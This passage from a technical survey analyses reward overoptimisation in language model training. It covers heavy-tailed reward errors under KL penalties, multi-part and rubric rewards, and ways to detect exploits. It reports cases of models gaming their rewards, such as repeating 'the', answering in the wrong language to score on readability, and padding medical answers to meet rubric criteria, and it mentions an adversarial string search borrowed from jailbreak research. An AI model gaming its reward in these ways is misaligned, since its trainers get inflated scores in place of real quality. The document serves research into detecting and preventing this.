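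A model with a maximum text length has finitely many outputs, so its reward is bounded and an optimum always exists, but that optimum can still be a bad policy. Suppose that the error has tail x⁻² up to a cap of one million, with the remaining probability of 10⁻¹² at the cap, and that V is an independent standard Gaussian. At β = 50,000, about 0.05% of the optimal policy's outputs are at or near the cap. At β = 40,000 the share is about 7%, and at 30,000 it is 99.7%. The mean of V is 1/β, which is practically zero at all three values. It reaches 1 only at β = 1, when practically every output is an exploit and the KL divergence is about 28 nats.

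Best-of-n is less exposed, because it can't multiply any output's probability by more than n. With the uncapped tail x⁻², the best of a million samples has an average reward of about 1,770 at a divergence of 12.8 nats, while other policies at that divergence can have arbitrarily high average rewards. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) bound the gain from best-of-n by a multiple of (log n)^(1/a) for rewards with a stretched-exponential tail exp(-qx^a). They conclude that best-of-n avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart. But their bound limits only the proxy reward U, and V can decline even when U grows slowly, as happened in the best-of-n simulations by Kwa and colleagues.

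Zhang and colleagues propose replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence of order α above 1. This averages a power of the probability ratio instead of its logarithm, so large ratios increase it more. The policy in the example above has a KL divergence of 1.28 × 10⁻⁵ nats but a Rényi divergence of order 2 of about 0.69. The optimum under a Rényi limit reweights outputs by a power of the amount by which U exceeds some threshold, and the proxy reward stays bounded if U has a finite moment of order α/(α - 1). For a tail of x⁻², that requires α above 2.

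### Light-tailed errors

Theorem 4 of Kwa and colleagues covers the favourable case. If V and X are light-tailed, V has no upper limit and U = V + X has a continuous distribution, then the mean of V under the optimal policy tends to infinity as β falls to zero. The formal statement omits the assumption that V and X are independent, but the paper's discussion of limitations and the forum post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* both include it.

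When V and X are independent, the optimum tilts them separately, because the weight exp(U/β) is exp(V/β) times exp(X/β). V then follows its own distribution tilted by 1/β, whatever the distribution of X, and its mean grows without limit as 1/β does. A larger error does add more to the KL divergence. If V and X are standard Gaussians and β = 0.2, both have mean 5 at the optimum and the total divergence is 25 nats. If X has variance 9 instead, V still has mean 5, but the total is 125 nats.

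This argument needs the tilted law to exist for every β, and light tails as defined here don't guarantee that. Let X be exponential with rate 1. A policy that changes only the error, giving it an exponential law with mean m, has a KL divergence of m - 1 - log m. Apart from the constant mean of V, its objective is

m - β(m - 1 - log m).

For β = 2 this is largest at m = 2, as the tilted law predicts. For β = 1 it equals 1 + log m, and for smaller β it grows in proportion to m. The objective therefore has no maximum when 1/β is at least the rate of the exponential, so the limit in Theorem 4 refers to policies that don't exist. If V starts as a standard Gaussian, its mean approaches λ as 1/β approaches the rate λ from below. This is the same ceiling as under selection, but the mean error goes to infinity. The theorem does hold for independent V and X if E[exp(sU)] is finite for every s, as it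 is for Gaussian variables.

Without independence, even Gaussian-like tails aren't enough. In the earlier counterexample, errors occur only when V is between -1 and 1, and tilting multiplies the weight of outputs in that range by an extra factor of exp(2/β²). This outweighs the effect of tilting on error-free outputs with large V, so the mean of V tends to 1 under the KL penalty as well.

### What training finds

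These results concern policies that are optimal or merely available, and training may not reach either kind. A neural network can represent only some policies. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that maximising the penalised objective over a restricted set of policies selects the policy R in that set with the smallest D(R‖Q), which may still be far from the tilted law Q.

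During training, the model also learns from the outputs it samples. In the example for Theorem 1, the base model produces a reward above one million once in 10¹² outputs. A run that drew ten million outputs from it would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing even one such reward.

An exploit that turns up may spread slowly at first. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an approximate update rule in which the change in an output's probability is proportional to that probability. If an exploit's probability p grows at a rate proportional to p(1 - p), it takes as long to rise from one in a million to 1% as from 1% to 99%. A plot of the reward would show a long flat stretch and then a steep rise, even though the update rule never changed. A jump in reward during training therefore doesn't require the reward to be heavy-tailed.

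Behaviours that merely accompany a high reward can spread too. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks them with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates the change in a trait's average to its covariance with success. In a small simulated policy, traits positively correlated with the reward became more common and negatively correlated traits became rarer. Tilting follows the same rule exactly, since the mean of any trait changes as s increases at a rate equal to the trait's covariance with U under the tilted law.

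Training can find an extreme exploit if there is a gradual route to it. Kwa and colleagues trained a language model of about a billion parameters with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and added a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared. They adjusted the KL penalty during training towards a target of 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more often than usual. Later its texts were full of the word, and the proxy reward passed one billion. Each extra "the" presumably raised the score, so training didn't have to find the final behaviour by chance. Kwa and colleagues note that limiting the size of the rewards would have prevented this result.

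The starting policy alone doesn't determine when an exploit takes over. *SimHack* (2026) measures the first training step at which at least half of the sampled outputs exploit the reward. Some policies that exploited it more often before training took much longer to reach that point than policies that had rarely exploited it. The same starting policy also reached that point at very different times under different training settings.

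## Rewards made of many components

When a reward is a sum of parts, such as scores for helpfulness, correctness and style, a gain can come from all of them or from one. For tasks without a checkable answer, many developers use a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. A language model checks the answer against each criterion, and the reward is usually a weighted sum of the results.

### How variance divides the gain

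Let the reward be U = w₁R₁ + ... + w_K R_K, where the parts are independent Gaussians and part i has standard deviation σᵢ. The tilting factor exp(sU) splits into one factor exp(swᵢRᵢ) per part, which raises the mean of part i by swᵢσᵢ². Its contribution to U therefore rises by swᵢ²σᵢ², and its share of the gain is

wᵢ²σᵢ² / (w₁²σ₁² + ... + w_K²σ_K²).

This share is the same for every s. If ten parts each have weight 1, and nine have standard deviation 1 while the tenth has standard deviation 5, the tenth supplies 25/34 of the gain, or about 74%. Each of the others supplies about 3%.

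For other light-tailed parts, the formula holds only when s is small. A criterion that the model meets with probability p has variance p(1 - p), so one it meets half the time initially gains about 25 times as much as one it meets 1% of the time. Weak optimisation therefore improves the hardest criteria very little. The judge can add to this imbalance. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that even a judge that correctly separates good from bad answers may do so by different amounts on different criteria, so criteria with equal weights contribute unequal gains.

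The same variance shares appear in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. GRPO samples a group of outputs for each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, sets how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of each output. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that when the parts are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation between part i and the advantage is σᵢ/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the total reward. Squaring this correlation gives part i's share of the variance. If two parts have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98.

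They also trained small language models to translate English into readable Japanese or Chinese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. In the Japanese task, the readability reward varied more than the accuracy reward. GRPO raised a Llama model's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. Some of the model's outputs were simple English sentences, which the readability measure scored highly. In the Chinese task, the share of outputs that were not in Chinese rose from 14.7% to 68.7%.

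### Normalising each part

The obvious remedy is to divide each part by its own standard deviation before adding. Ichihara and colleagues do this within each group, in a method they call MO-GRPO. If the K parts are uncorrelated, each then has the same correlation with the advantage, 1/√K. In the Chinese task, 5.6% of MO-GRPO's outputs were in the wrong language, and a separate judge preferred the trained model to the original in 71.7% of comparisons, against 33.2% for GRPO. But a simple penalty for text in the wrong language helped GRPO almost as much. It reduced such outputs to 1.2%, and with the penalty GRPO won 71.5% of comparisons and MO-GRPO won 74.0%. Most of normalisation's advantage in this task therefore came from preventing one exploit, writing in the wrong language.

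*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method for a different reason. Suppose a group has two outputs and two yes-or-no rewards. If one output earns nothing, GRPO gives the other the same advantage, 0.71, whether it earns one reward or both. Normalising the rewards separately gives it 0.71 for one reward and 1.41 for both. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to call external software, separate normalisation raised its average accuracy over five runs from 30.2% to 32.8%, and the share of correctly formatted outputs from 76.3% to 80.7%.

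In a mathematics task, the model received one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length reward was easier to earn, and under both GRPO and GDPO it reached its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness dropped. Correctness then recovered more under GDPO, which normalises the two rewards separately. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.8% before training, 23.1% after GRPO and 29.4% after GDPO.

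Normalisation can magnify small differences. If seven of eight outputs get the same score on some part and the eighth scores higher by any amount, the eighth's normalised score is √7, or about 2.6. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that the noise in GRPO's updates is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward. If only one part varies within a group, dividing by the standard deviation also cancels that part's weight. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), agents received an additional reward for predicting their next observation. Changing that reward's coefficient over a tenfold range made no difference, and training collapsed every time.

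A heavy-tailed part can dominate the total even when all parts have equal variance, because rescaling a variable doesn't change the type of its tail. For example, a reward might have ten independent parts, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, where nine are Gaussian and the tenth is a shifted and rescaled Pareto variable with α = 3. Among outcomes with a total of at least 20, which is 6.3 standard deviations of the sum, the Pareto part supplies about 95% of the total on average. Normalising within small groups limits the effect of an exploit on a single update, since no output in a group of eight can score above √7. But an extreme exploit still gets nearly this maximum whenever it appears, and it shrinks the differences among the other seven outputs on that part almost to zero.

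### What the largest weight does

Weights matter far more for some tails than for others. Gantert, Ramanan and Rembart (2014), in *Large Deviations for Weighted Sums of Stretched Exponential Random Variables*, consider n independent copies of a variable with mean m and a tail like exp(-x^r), where r is between 0 and 1. The weights are non-negative and can change with n. Their sum tends to s₁, and n times the largest weight tends to s. For every x above the expected value s₁m,

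log P(weighted sum ≥ x) / n^r → -((x - s₁m)/s)^r.

With equal weights of 1/n, both s and s₁ are 1, and the theorem gives the ordinary result for averages. In general, the largest weight determines how the excess arises, and the other weights matter only through their sum. In the proof of the lower bound, the summand with the largest weight supplies the whole excess x - s₁m by reaching about n(x - s₁m)/s, while the others stay near their mean. For light-tailed summands, by contrast, the rate depends on all the weights. *Large deviations for infinite weighted sums of stretched exponential random variables* (2019) extends the theorem to infinitely many summands.

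A larger weight has the same effect as the larger scale in the comparison of V and X. Suppose ten independent parts have the same distribution, and one has weight 2 while the others have weight 1. If the parts are Gaussian, the part with double weight supplies 4/13 of the gain, or 31%. If they have power tails x⁻³, the jump comes from that part in 8 of 17 cases, or 47%, when the total is very high. If their tails are exp(-√x), that part is about 1,200 times as likely as the other nine together to cause an excess of 1,000, but only about twice as likely to cause an excess of 100. The theorem describes only the logarithm of the probability, so it is little help for such moderate totals.

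The restriction to non-negative weights matters for rewards that include penalties. Gantert, Ramanan and Rembart give an example in which a third of the weights are negative and the summands have a heavier lower tail than upper tail. A high total then comes from a negatively weighted summand taking an extremely low value. In a reward, this would be a penalty score so far below zero that subtracting it adds a very large amount to the total.

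### Limiting what one part can add

A bounded transform stops any single part from adding an unlimited amount. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, use reward models that developers fit to pairwise comparisons. In such a model, σ(r - r′) is the probability that a rater prefers an answer with reward r to one with reward r′, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(-z)) is the sigmoid function. They choose a reference answer with reward r_ref and replace r with

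log σ(r - r_ref),

the logarithm of the probability that a rater prefers the answer to the reference.

Far below the reference, the transform is nearly linear, so improving a bad answer raises the transformed reward almost as much as the raw reward. Above the reference, the transform levels off. A part that equals its reference contributes log(1/2), or -0.69, and even an infinite score would raise that only to 0. If one answer beats the reference with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.999, then with β = 1, tilting by the raw reward multiplies the odds of the second answer relative to the first by about 10, while tilting by the transformed reward multiplies them by about 1.01.

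If the judgements are independent once the answer is fixed, the sum of the transformed rewards is the logarithm of the probability that the answer beats its reference on every property. Suppose one answer beats the references for helpfulness and harmlessness with probability 0.9 each, and another beats them with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99. Their raw rewards have the same sum, but tilting by the transformed sum favours the first, more balanced answer by a factor of 1.8.

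Wang and colleagues trained a small language model with both sums at many strengths of the KL penalty. They counted an answer as a success only if an evaluator not used in training scored it above the original model's median on both properties. The transformed sum did better at every KL divergence, while the raw sum's results declined at high divergences. But the choice of reference is essential. In a test on helpfulness alone, applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting a reference gave worse results than the raw reward.

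### When cheap criteria replace important ones

Rubric criteria are already bounded, since each is either met or not, but their sum can still reward the wrong answers. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters learned to answer medical questions, with a weighted sum of criteria as its reward. Its score on detailed rubrics of the same kind rose from 26.6 to 32.1. On separate criteria written by physicians, which mostly concern whether the answer gets the main decision right, its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Under a sum, a reminder to drink water can add as much to the score as a correct decision about whether the patient needs urgent care, and it is much easier to produce.

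One remedy is to make the easy reward conditional on the hard one. Liu and colleagues first tried lowering the weight of the length reward with a 7-billion-parameter model. Weights of 0.75 and 0.5 had little effect, and only 0.25 clearly weakened adherence to the length limit on AIME. They then gave the length reward only for correct answers. With separate normalisation, this raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7% and the share of answers over the limit from 0.2% to 12.3%.

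Rubrics can have similar conditions. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the whole reward to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two or more. *RUBAS* (2026), which concerns the safety of AI agents, gives a whole group of criteria a penalty score if the agent violates a strict criterion in it.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests this kind of grouping. Each group adds its weight to the reward only if the answer meets all of its criteria. In a group of five independent criteria, a small increase in the probability of meeting one of them raises the expected reward by that increase times the group's weight times the probability of meeting the other four. That last probability is 1/16 if the model meets each of the other four half of the time, and 0.66 if it meets each of them 90% of the time. Under a sum with equal weights, the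 corresponding factor would be 1/5 in both cases. Getting better at isolated easy criteria therefore raises the expected reward only a little, while completing a group raises it a lot.

| Reward, 4-billion-parameter model | Physicians' criteria | Detailed rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
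| Rewritten groups with explicit failure conditions | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| All criteria in one group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Grouping the unchanged criteria recovers about a third of the loss, while changing the weights recovers none of it. A single overall score from the judge works about as well as strict conditions. None of the variants returns to the original 54.1 on the physicians' criteria.

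Putting all criteria in one group amounts to taking the minimum, because the minimum of several yes-or-no scores is 1 only if all of them are. When the parts are independent, their minimum is very hard to raise with one jump. If ten parts each have the tail x⁻³, the probability that at least one exceeds 100 is about 1 in 100,000, but the probability that all ten do is 10⁻⁶⁰. The few-big-jumps principle likewise allows for several jumps when several totals must be high. However, using a single group of criteria weakens the learning signal. In about two thirds of the sampled groups of answers, every answer received the same reward, so GRPO could learn nothing from those groups.

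### Many parts with one cause

All the parts of a reward can rise together because they respond to the same feature, such as length or a confident tone. Suppose a reward is the sum of 50 parts of the form Rᵢ = √0.1 F + eᵢ, where F is the shared feature and eᵢ is noise that affects only part i. F and the noise terms are independent standard Gaussians. F contributes 50² × 0.1 = 250 to the variance of the sum and the noise contributes 50, so F supplies 5/6 of the gain on average.

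Tilting by s raises every part by 6s, of which 5s comes from the feature F and s from the part's own noise. A chart of the parts would show 50 equal increases, which looks like broad improvement. Comparing the parts in pairs would hardly reveal F, because the correlation between any two is only 0.09. Adding more parts of this kind increases F's share of the gain, from half with 10 parts to 95% with 200.

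Judges can create such a feature themselves if their general impression of an answer influences all its separate scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this "halo" in essay scores from 12 language models. After statistical adjustment, the scores for different traits still had an average correlation of 0.26, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. If a single common factor caused this correlation between the errors in ten scores, it would account for 78% of the variance of their sum.

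A shared feature can also be what developers want. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) treats all the criteria as evidence about one underlying quality and gives more influence to the criteria that best distinguish between the current answers. On difficult medical and scientific criteria, this method scored 2.8 to 5.6 points higher than ordinary GRPO. The benefit depends on that underlying quality being the right one.

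*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) suggests that many small gains in reward can come with worse answers. In the medical and scientific rubrics it studied, 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that reward an answer for containing something. In a medical run with an accurate judge, answers went from meeting 27.6% of these criteria to meeting 42.5%. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. Adding more material would explain both the many small gains and the loss of quality, although the paper's evidence is, by its own account, correlational.

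Remedies that help against a single dominant part do little against a shared feature. In the example with 50 parts, normalisation changes nothing because the parts already have equal variances. *CorrGRPO* (2026) normalises each reward separately and then adjusts for correlations between rewards, but it does this by multiplying the whole advantage by one factor, which leaves the feature's share unchanged. A log-sigmoid transform limits how much each part can gain, but the shared feature F still raises all the parts at once.

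Rewarding the minimum of the parts instead of their sum doesn't help either. Raising the means of all 50 parts by 1 through their separate noise terms takes 25 nats of KL divergence, while doing it through F alone takes 5. The combination with the lowest KL divergence takes 4.2 nats and gets 5/6 of the increase from F, the same share as under the sum.

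## How to tell a broad shift from an exploit

After training, a developer usually sees only that the average reward has risen. Comparing scores from before and after training can show whether the rise came from most outputs or a few, and from most components of the reward or one. The upper tail of the scores gives some warning of what stronger optimisation would do, but all of these measurements can mislead.

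### How concentrated the gain is

If the reward is a sum of components, the simplest measure is the largest component's share of the total gain. A concentration index adds up the squares of all the shares, and its reciprocal is an effective number of components. Ten equal shares give an effective number of 10. In the earlier example of ten Gaussian parts, where one has five times the standard deviation of the others, the shares are 74% for that part and 3% for each of the others, and the effective number is 1.8.

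Both measures depend on how the developer divided the reward into components. The reward with 50 parts and one shared feature has an effective number of 50, although that feature supplies 5/6 of the gain. Shares are also hard to interpret when some components fall. If one rises by 3 and another falls by 2, the net gain is 1 and the first component's share is 300%.

Outputs from before and after training can be matched by rank, since they have no natural pairing. The gain in the mean equals the average difference between the new and old scores at each rank. Suppose the mean rises by 0.5. If every output improved by 0.5, the difference is 0.5 at every rank, and the median also rises by 0.5. If instead one output in 1,000 gained 500 points and the others stayed the same, nearly all of the difference is at the very top ranks, and the median hardly moves.

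A mean that rises more than the median doesn't prove there is an exploit. Tilting an exponential distribution from mean 1 to mean 2 is a collective shift, yet it raises the median by only 0.69, and the top 1% of ranks account for 5.6% of the gain. A rise in the median doesn't rule out an exploit either, because an exploit that appears in most outputs, such as flattery, raises the median as much as a real improvement would.

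### Removing a feature and scoring again

A more direct test is to delete a suspected feature from the outputs and score them again. The fall in reward estimates how much the feature contributed. The test works poorly if features can replace each other. If an output contains two phrases and either one earns the full bonus, deleting one doesn't change the score. The edited text may also be unlike anything in the reward model's training data, and the score may then change for an unrelated reason.

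Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, encountered the second problem when they removed the question from the reward model's input instead of part of the answer. A language model wrote 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems, and the reward model, Tulu-3 8B, scored them. Best-of-n selection showed no clear decline in correctness when the reward model scored the question and answer together, but when it scored the answer alone, correctness peaked at 4 samples and was 6 percentage points lower at 256.

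The missing question alone can't explain the failure. When Gui and colleagues kept the question's place in the chat format and masked only its content, the decline shrank to 0.8 points, which could be chance. The change of format may therefore have contributed.

### Looking at the tail

A quantile plot shows the sorted scores against the values expected from a reference distribution. If the two distributions have the same shape, the points lie on a straight line. Against an exponential reference, a curve that keeps bending upwards suggests a heavy tail, and one that bends downwards suggests a light tail. The highest few points matter most but vary most from sample to sample.

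The Hill estimator measures the exponent of a power tail. Sort the scores from highest to lowest as x₁, x₂, and so on, choose a number k, and compute

H = (1/k) × [log(x₁/x_(k+1)) + ... + log(x_k/x_(k+1))].

The Hill estimator H is the average amount by which the logarithms of the k largest scores exceed the logarithm of the next largest score. If the probability of a score above x falls like x^(-α), these excesses are roughly exponentially distributed with mean 1/α, so H should be close to 1/α. Analysts plot H for many values of k and look for a range where it is stable.

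The estimator returns a positive number for light tails too. For the top 1% of a large standard Gaussian sample, it gives about 0.13, as if the tail had an exponent of 7.7. It also changes when we add a constant to every score. Adding 10 to the same Gaussian sample lowers H to about 0.027. This is a problem for reward models trained on comparisons, because the zero point of their scores is arbitrary.

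Formal tests don't settle the matter either. Klar discusses 40 losses from wind catastrophes, for which earlier tests had found no evidence against a Pareto distribution. He plots the average difference between two large losses as a share of their sum. This share would stay constant as the threshold rises if the losses followed a Pareto distribution, but for the wind losses it falls from 0.45 to 0.16, which would correspond to exponents from 0.79 to 2.89.

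No finite sample can prove that a reward is heavy-tailed. If text length is limited, every reward is bounded and therefore strictly light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range. A finite sample can't rule out such a tail either. If one output in a million contains an exploit, there is a 97% chance that 30,000 samples contain none.

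Simulations by Gui and colleagues show that the effect of a heavy-tailed error can go undetected even with hundreds of samples. They added an independent error with a power-law tail to a bounded true value, then selected the sample with the highest total from up to 512. As the number of samples grew, the selected sample's true value always rose and then fell when the tail exponent was 6 or less. With an exponent of 30 it rose throughout, although in theory it must eventually return to its starting level.

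Some of this work uses "heavy tail" differently. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) rescale the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and apply the Hill estimator to their distance from 1. A heavy tail here means that many responses score close to the maximum. The estimates differ widely between prompts, and Hsu et al. warn that they can be very noisy with fewer than 50 samples.

### The Gaussian benchmark

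Another approach is to compare the gain in reward with the KL divergence D that produced it. Suppose the reward under the base model is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Kullback's inequality then gives, for every positive s,

gain ≤ D/s + σ²s/2.

The right side is smallest at s = √(2D)/σ, where it equals σ√(2D). The tilted law reaches this bound, so the largest possible gain is

σ√(2·KL).

At 8 nats, for example, it is 4 standard deviations. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* uses the same argument for the true reward.

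If the estimates of σ and D are right, a gain above the benchmark shows that the reward is not Gaussian under the base model. It doesn't show that the tail is heavy or that the model has found an exploit. An exponential reward with standard deviation 1 can gain 7.1 at 5 nats, where the benchmark is 3.2, even though its tail isn't heavy. A real improvement can also exceed the benchmark. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and training takes a model from solving a problem once in 1,000 attempts to solving it every time. The average reward rises by almost 1 at 6.9 nats, more than eight times the benchmark of 0.12.

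A gain below the benchmark doesn't rule out an exploit, because much of the divergence may come from changes that don't affect the reward. Even a perfect match doesn't show which part of the reward rose. If V and X are independent Gaussians, their sum follows the benchmark exactly whether V accounts for 90% of the gain or 10%.

When there are many prompts, σ should measure how much scores vary between answers to the same prompt. Including the variation between easy and hard prompts makes the benchmark too high, which can hide a gain that exceeds the correct benchmark.

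### The experiments of Kwa and colleagues

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models that had done reasonably well on a standard benchmark. They tested an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia, with 1.4 billion parameters, and Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion.

They first scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. The Pythia model's scores looked approximately Gaussian. Starling's were harder to interpret. They had a slight skew to the right and a heavier tail than a Gaussian, and one outlier stood out in the exponential quantile plot. The Hill estimator was around 0.20 in one part of its range and fluctuated elsewhere. (The text of the paper names Llama 7B-chat as the second scorer here, but the plots are labelled Starling.)

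Random tokens don't resemble a language model's writing, so the researchers also had Llama 7B-chat generate 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens, each starting with five random tokens. Starling's scores for these sequences were approximately Gaussian but left-skewed. The exponential quantile plot bent downwards and the Hill estimator did not stabilise, which both suggest a light tail.

Kwa and colleagues searched for high-scoring strings with Accelerated Coordinate Gradient to reach rarer outputs. This method, from research on jailbreaks, repeatedly replaces tokens to raise a score. The best string scored 2.2377, compared with the base model's average of -0.3329, but the base model's log-probability of writing it was -1,339.70.

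Consider a policy that writes this string 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the base model. To a close approximation, its KL divergence and its gain are

0.01 × (log 0.01 + 1,339.70) ≈ 13.35 nats,

0.01 × (2.2377 + 0.3329) ≈ 0.026.

(The paper prints both formulas with a wrong sign, but its results are correct.) At the same divergence, the Gaussian benchmark is 5.2 standard deviations, so this string uses the KL budget very poorly. But the search maximised only the score, without favouring strings that the base model might plausibly write. A much more probable string with a less extreme score would be more dangerous, and this search could easily have missed it.

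### From the reward to the error

These tests measured the proxy reward U, but the theorems about catastrophic Goodhart concern the error X. If V and X are independent, a light-tailed U implies a light-tailed X. The moment-generating function of U is then the product of those of V and X, so it is finite at a positive s only if both of those functions are.

The inference fails without independence. Suppose that a few answers are disastrous, that the size of the harm has a power-law tail, and that the reward model scores these answers like any others. U then looks Gaussian, but X = U - V has a heavy upper tail because it is enormous for the disastrous answers. Kwa and colleagues think that a light-tailed sum of two heavy-tailed parts is unlikely in practice. It seems less unlikely for rare harms that raters overlook.

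### The curves of 2022

Measuring the true value as well avoids this inference. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made this affordable by replacing human raters with a fixed "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies and recorded the gold score. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

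- d(α - βd) for best-of-n
- d(α - β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where the constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall. The first peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at four times the KL divergence of the peak. The second falls more slowly and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

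They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, but at high divergences it seemed to grow roughly in proportion to d, as the Gaussian benchmark predicts. If V and X were independent Gaussians, the gold score would also grow in proportion to d, only more slowly. The gold score's decline must therefore come from an error that is not Gaussian or not independent of the true value. The curves don't show which, and because they are averages, they also don't show whether most answers got slightly worse or a few got much worse.

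The exact formulas may not mean much either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted well, but the best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fitted about as well.

### Newer reward models

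*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* repeats the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It proves that if true rewards are independent Gaussians, M comparisons can support a gain of at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2M)), however large the KL divergence. For 300,000 comparisons, the largest dataset in the study, this is 5.2 standard deviations. The √(log M) growth mentioned earlier explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the measured gains. So when the true reward levels off while KL divergence keeps rising, the cause may be a shortage of data rather than an exploit.

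Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) report the largest recent measurement of reward distributions in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. They used six newer reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. For one set of mathematics problems, they also tested which distributions fitted the scores. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen-based Skywork model, the fit to the scores of incorrect answers passed the test on 9% of problems for a Gaussian, 9% for Student's t, which has a power tail, and 41% for a skewed Gaussian. This suggests that the Gaussian fitted poorly mainly because the scores were asymmetric, rather than because they had heavy tails.

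Gaussian scores can still lead to overoptimisation if incorrect answers vary more than correct ones. Let correct answers have mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and incorrect answers mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. The highest score among n draws grows roughly like the mean plus √(2 log n) standard deviations, so the best incorrect answer catches up with the best correct one near

n = exp((2 - 0)²/(2 × (1.5 - 1)²)) = exp(8), or about 3,000.

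Yano and colleagues found that incorrect answers' scores had a larger average variance than correct answers' scores in 16 of 18 combinations of reward model and dataset. They take this as a sign that reward hacking may be frequent. But in 12 of the 18, the incorrect answers' scores had a longer lower tail than upper tail, so much of the extra variance may come from very bad answers with very low scores, which best-of-n never selects.

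Their selection results show how an average can hide failures. With the same Skywork model, accuracy over all problems rose from 33% at n = 32 to 39% at n = 8,192, but it fell from 16% to 5% on the problems they class as reward hacking.

Gui and colleagues question whether the tail of the scores is the right thing to measure at all. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores. Replacing every score by its exponential turns a Gaussian reward into a log-normal one, with a heavy tail, and changes no selection. What matters is Q(u), the average true value of outputs at rank u, because the expected true value of the selected output is

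the integral of Q(u) × n u^(n-1) over u from 0 to 1.

At n = 64, 47% of the selected outputs come from the top 1% of ranks. If Q never falls as u rises, taking more samples never lowers the average Q of the selected outputs.

They estimated the top of this curve for 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. In 6 of the 65 model-task combinations, all on the same programming task, the top eighth of responses was correct less often than average. On that task, using a 7-billion-parameter Starling model to pick the best of 32 responses lowered correctness by 16.5 percentage points compared with picking one at random.

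They then tested which measurements on one half of the data could predict where limiting n would help on the other half. A limit clearly helped in only 9 of 130 cases. On their scale, a perfect predictor scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The correctness of the top-ranked responses scored 0.98, and the reward model's ordinary accuracy at ranking answers scored 0.97. The spread of the upper tail of the scores, which can be measured without knowing the correct answers, scored 0.36.

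## What trained models show

When training raises a language model's reward, the gain can come from a broad improvement in quality, a few features spreading to most outputs, or narrow exploits. Researchers have found all three, and which one dominates seems to depend on the kind of reward. When the reward is learned from people's preferences, features such as length and flattery often spread. Automatic checks of a task's result can produce large real gains, but also exploits wherever the model can interfere with the check.

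The studies are hard to compare because they measure different things. A behaviour's reward share is how much of the rise in average reward it accounts for, its frequency is how often it occurs, and its severity is how much harm one occurrence does. A stock phrase that adds half a point to every output has the same reward share as an exploit that adds 50 points to one output in 100, but their frequencies are 100% and 1%. They may also differ in severity, for example if the phrase is harmless padding and the exploit deletes a user's files.

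### Broad improvement

InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with RLHF, is early evidence of broad improvement. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found that raters preferred the largest version's answers to those of the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. Raters who had supplied none of the training data had similar preferences, so the model had not merely learned the tastes of those who had. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, the share of answers with invented information fell from 41% to 21%. These figures are all frequencies, and the fall in invented information is the hardest to attribute to style, since a longer or more flattering answer is no more likely to be free of it.

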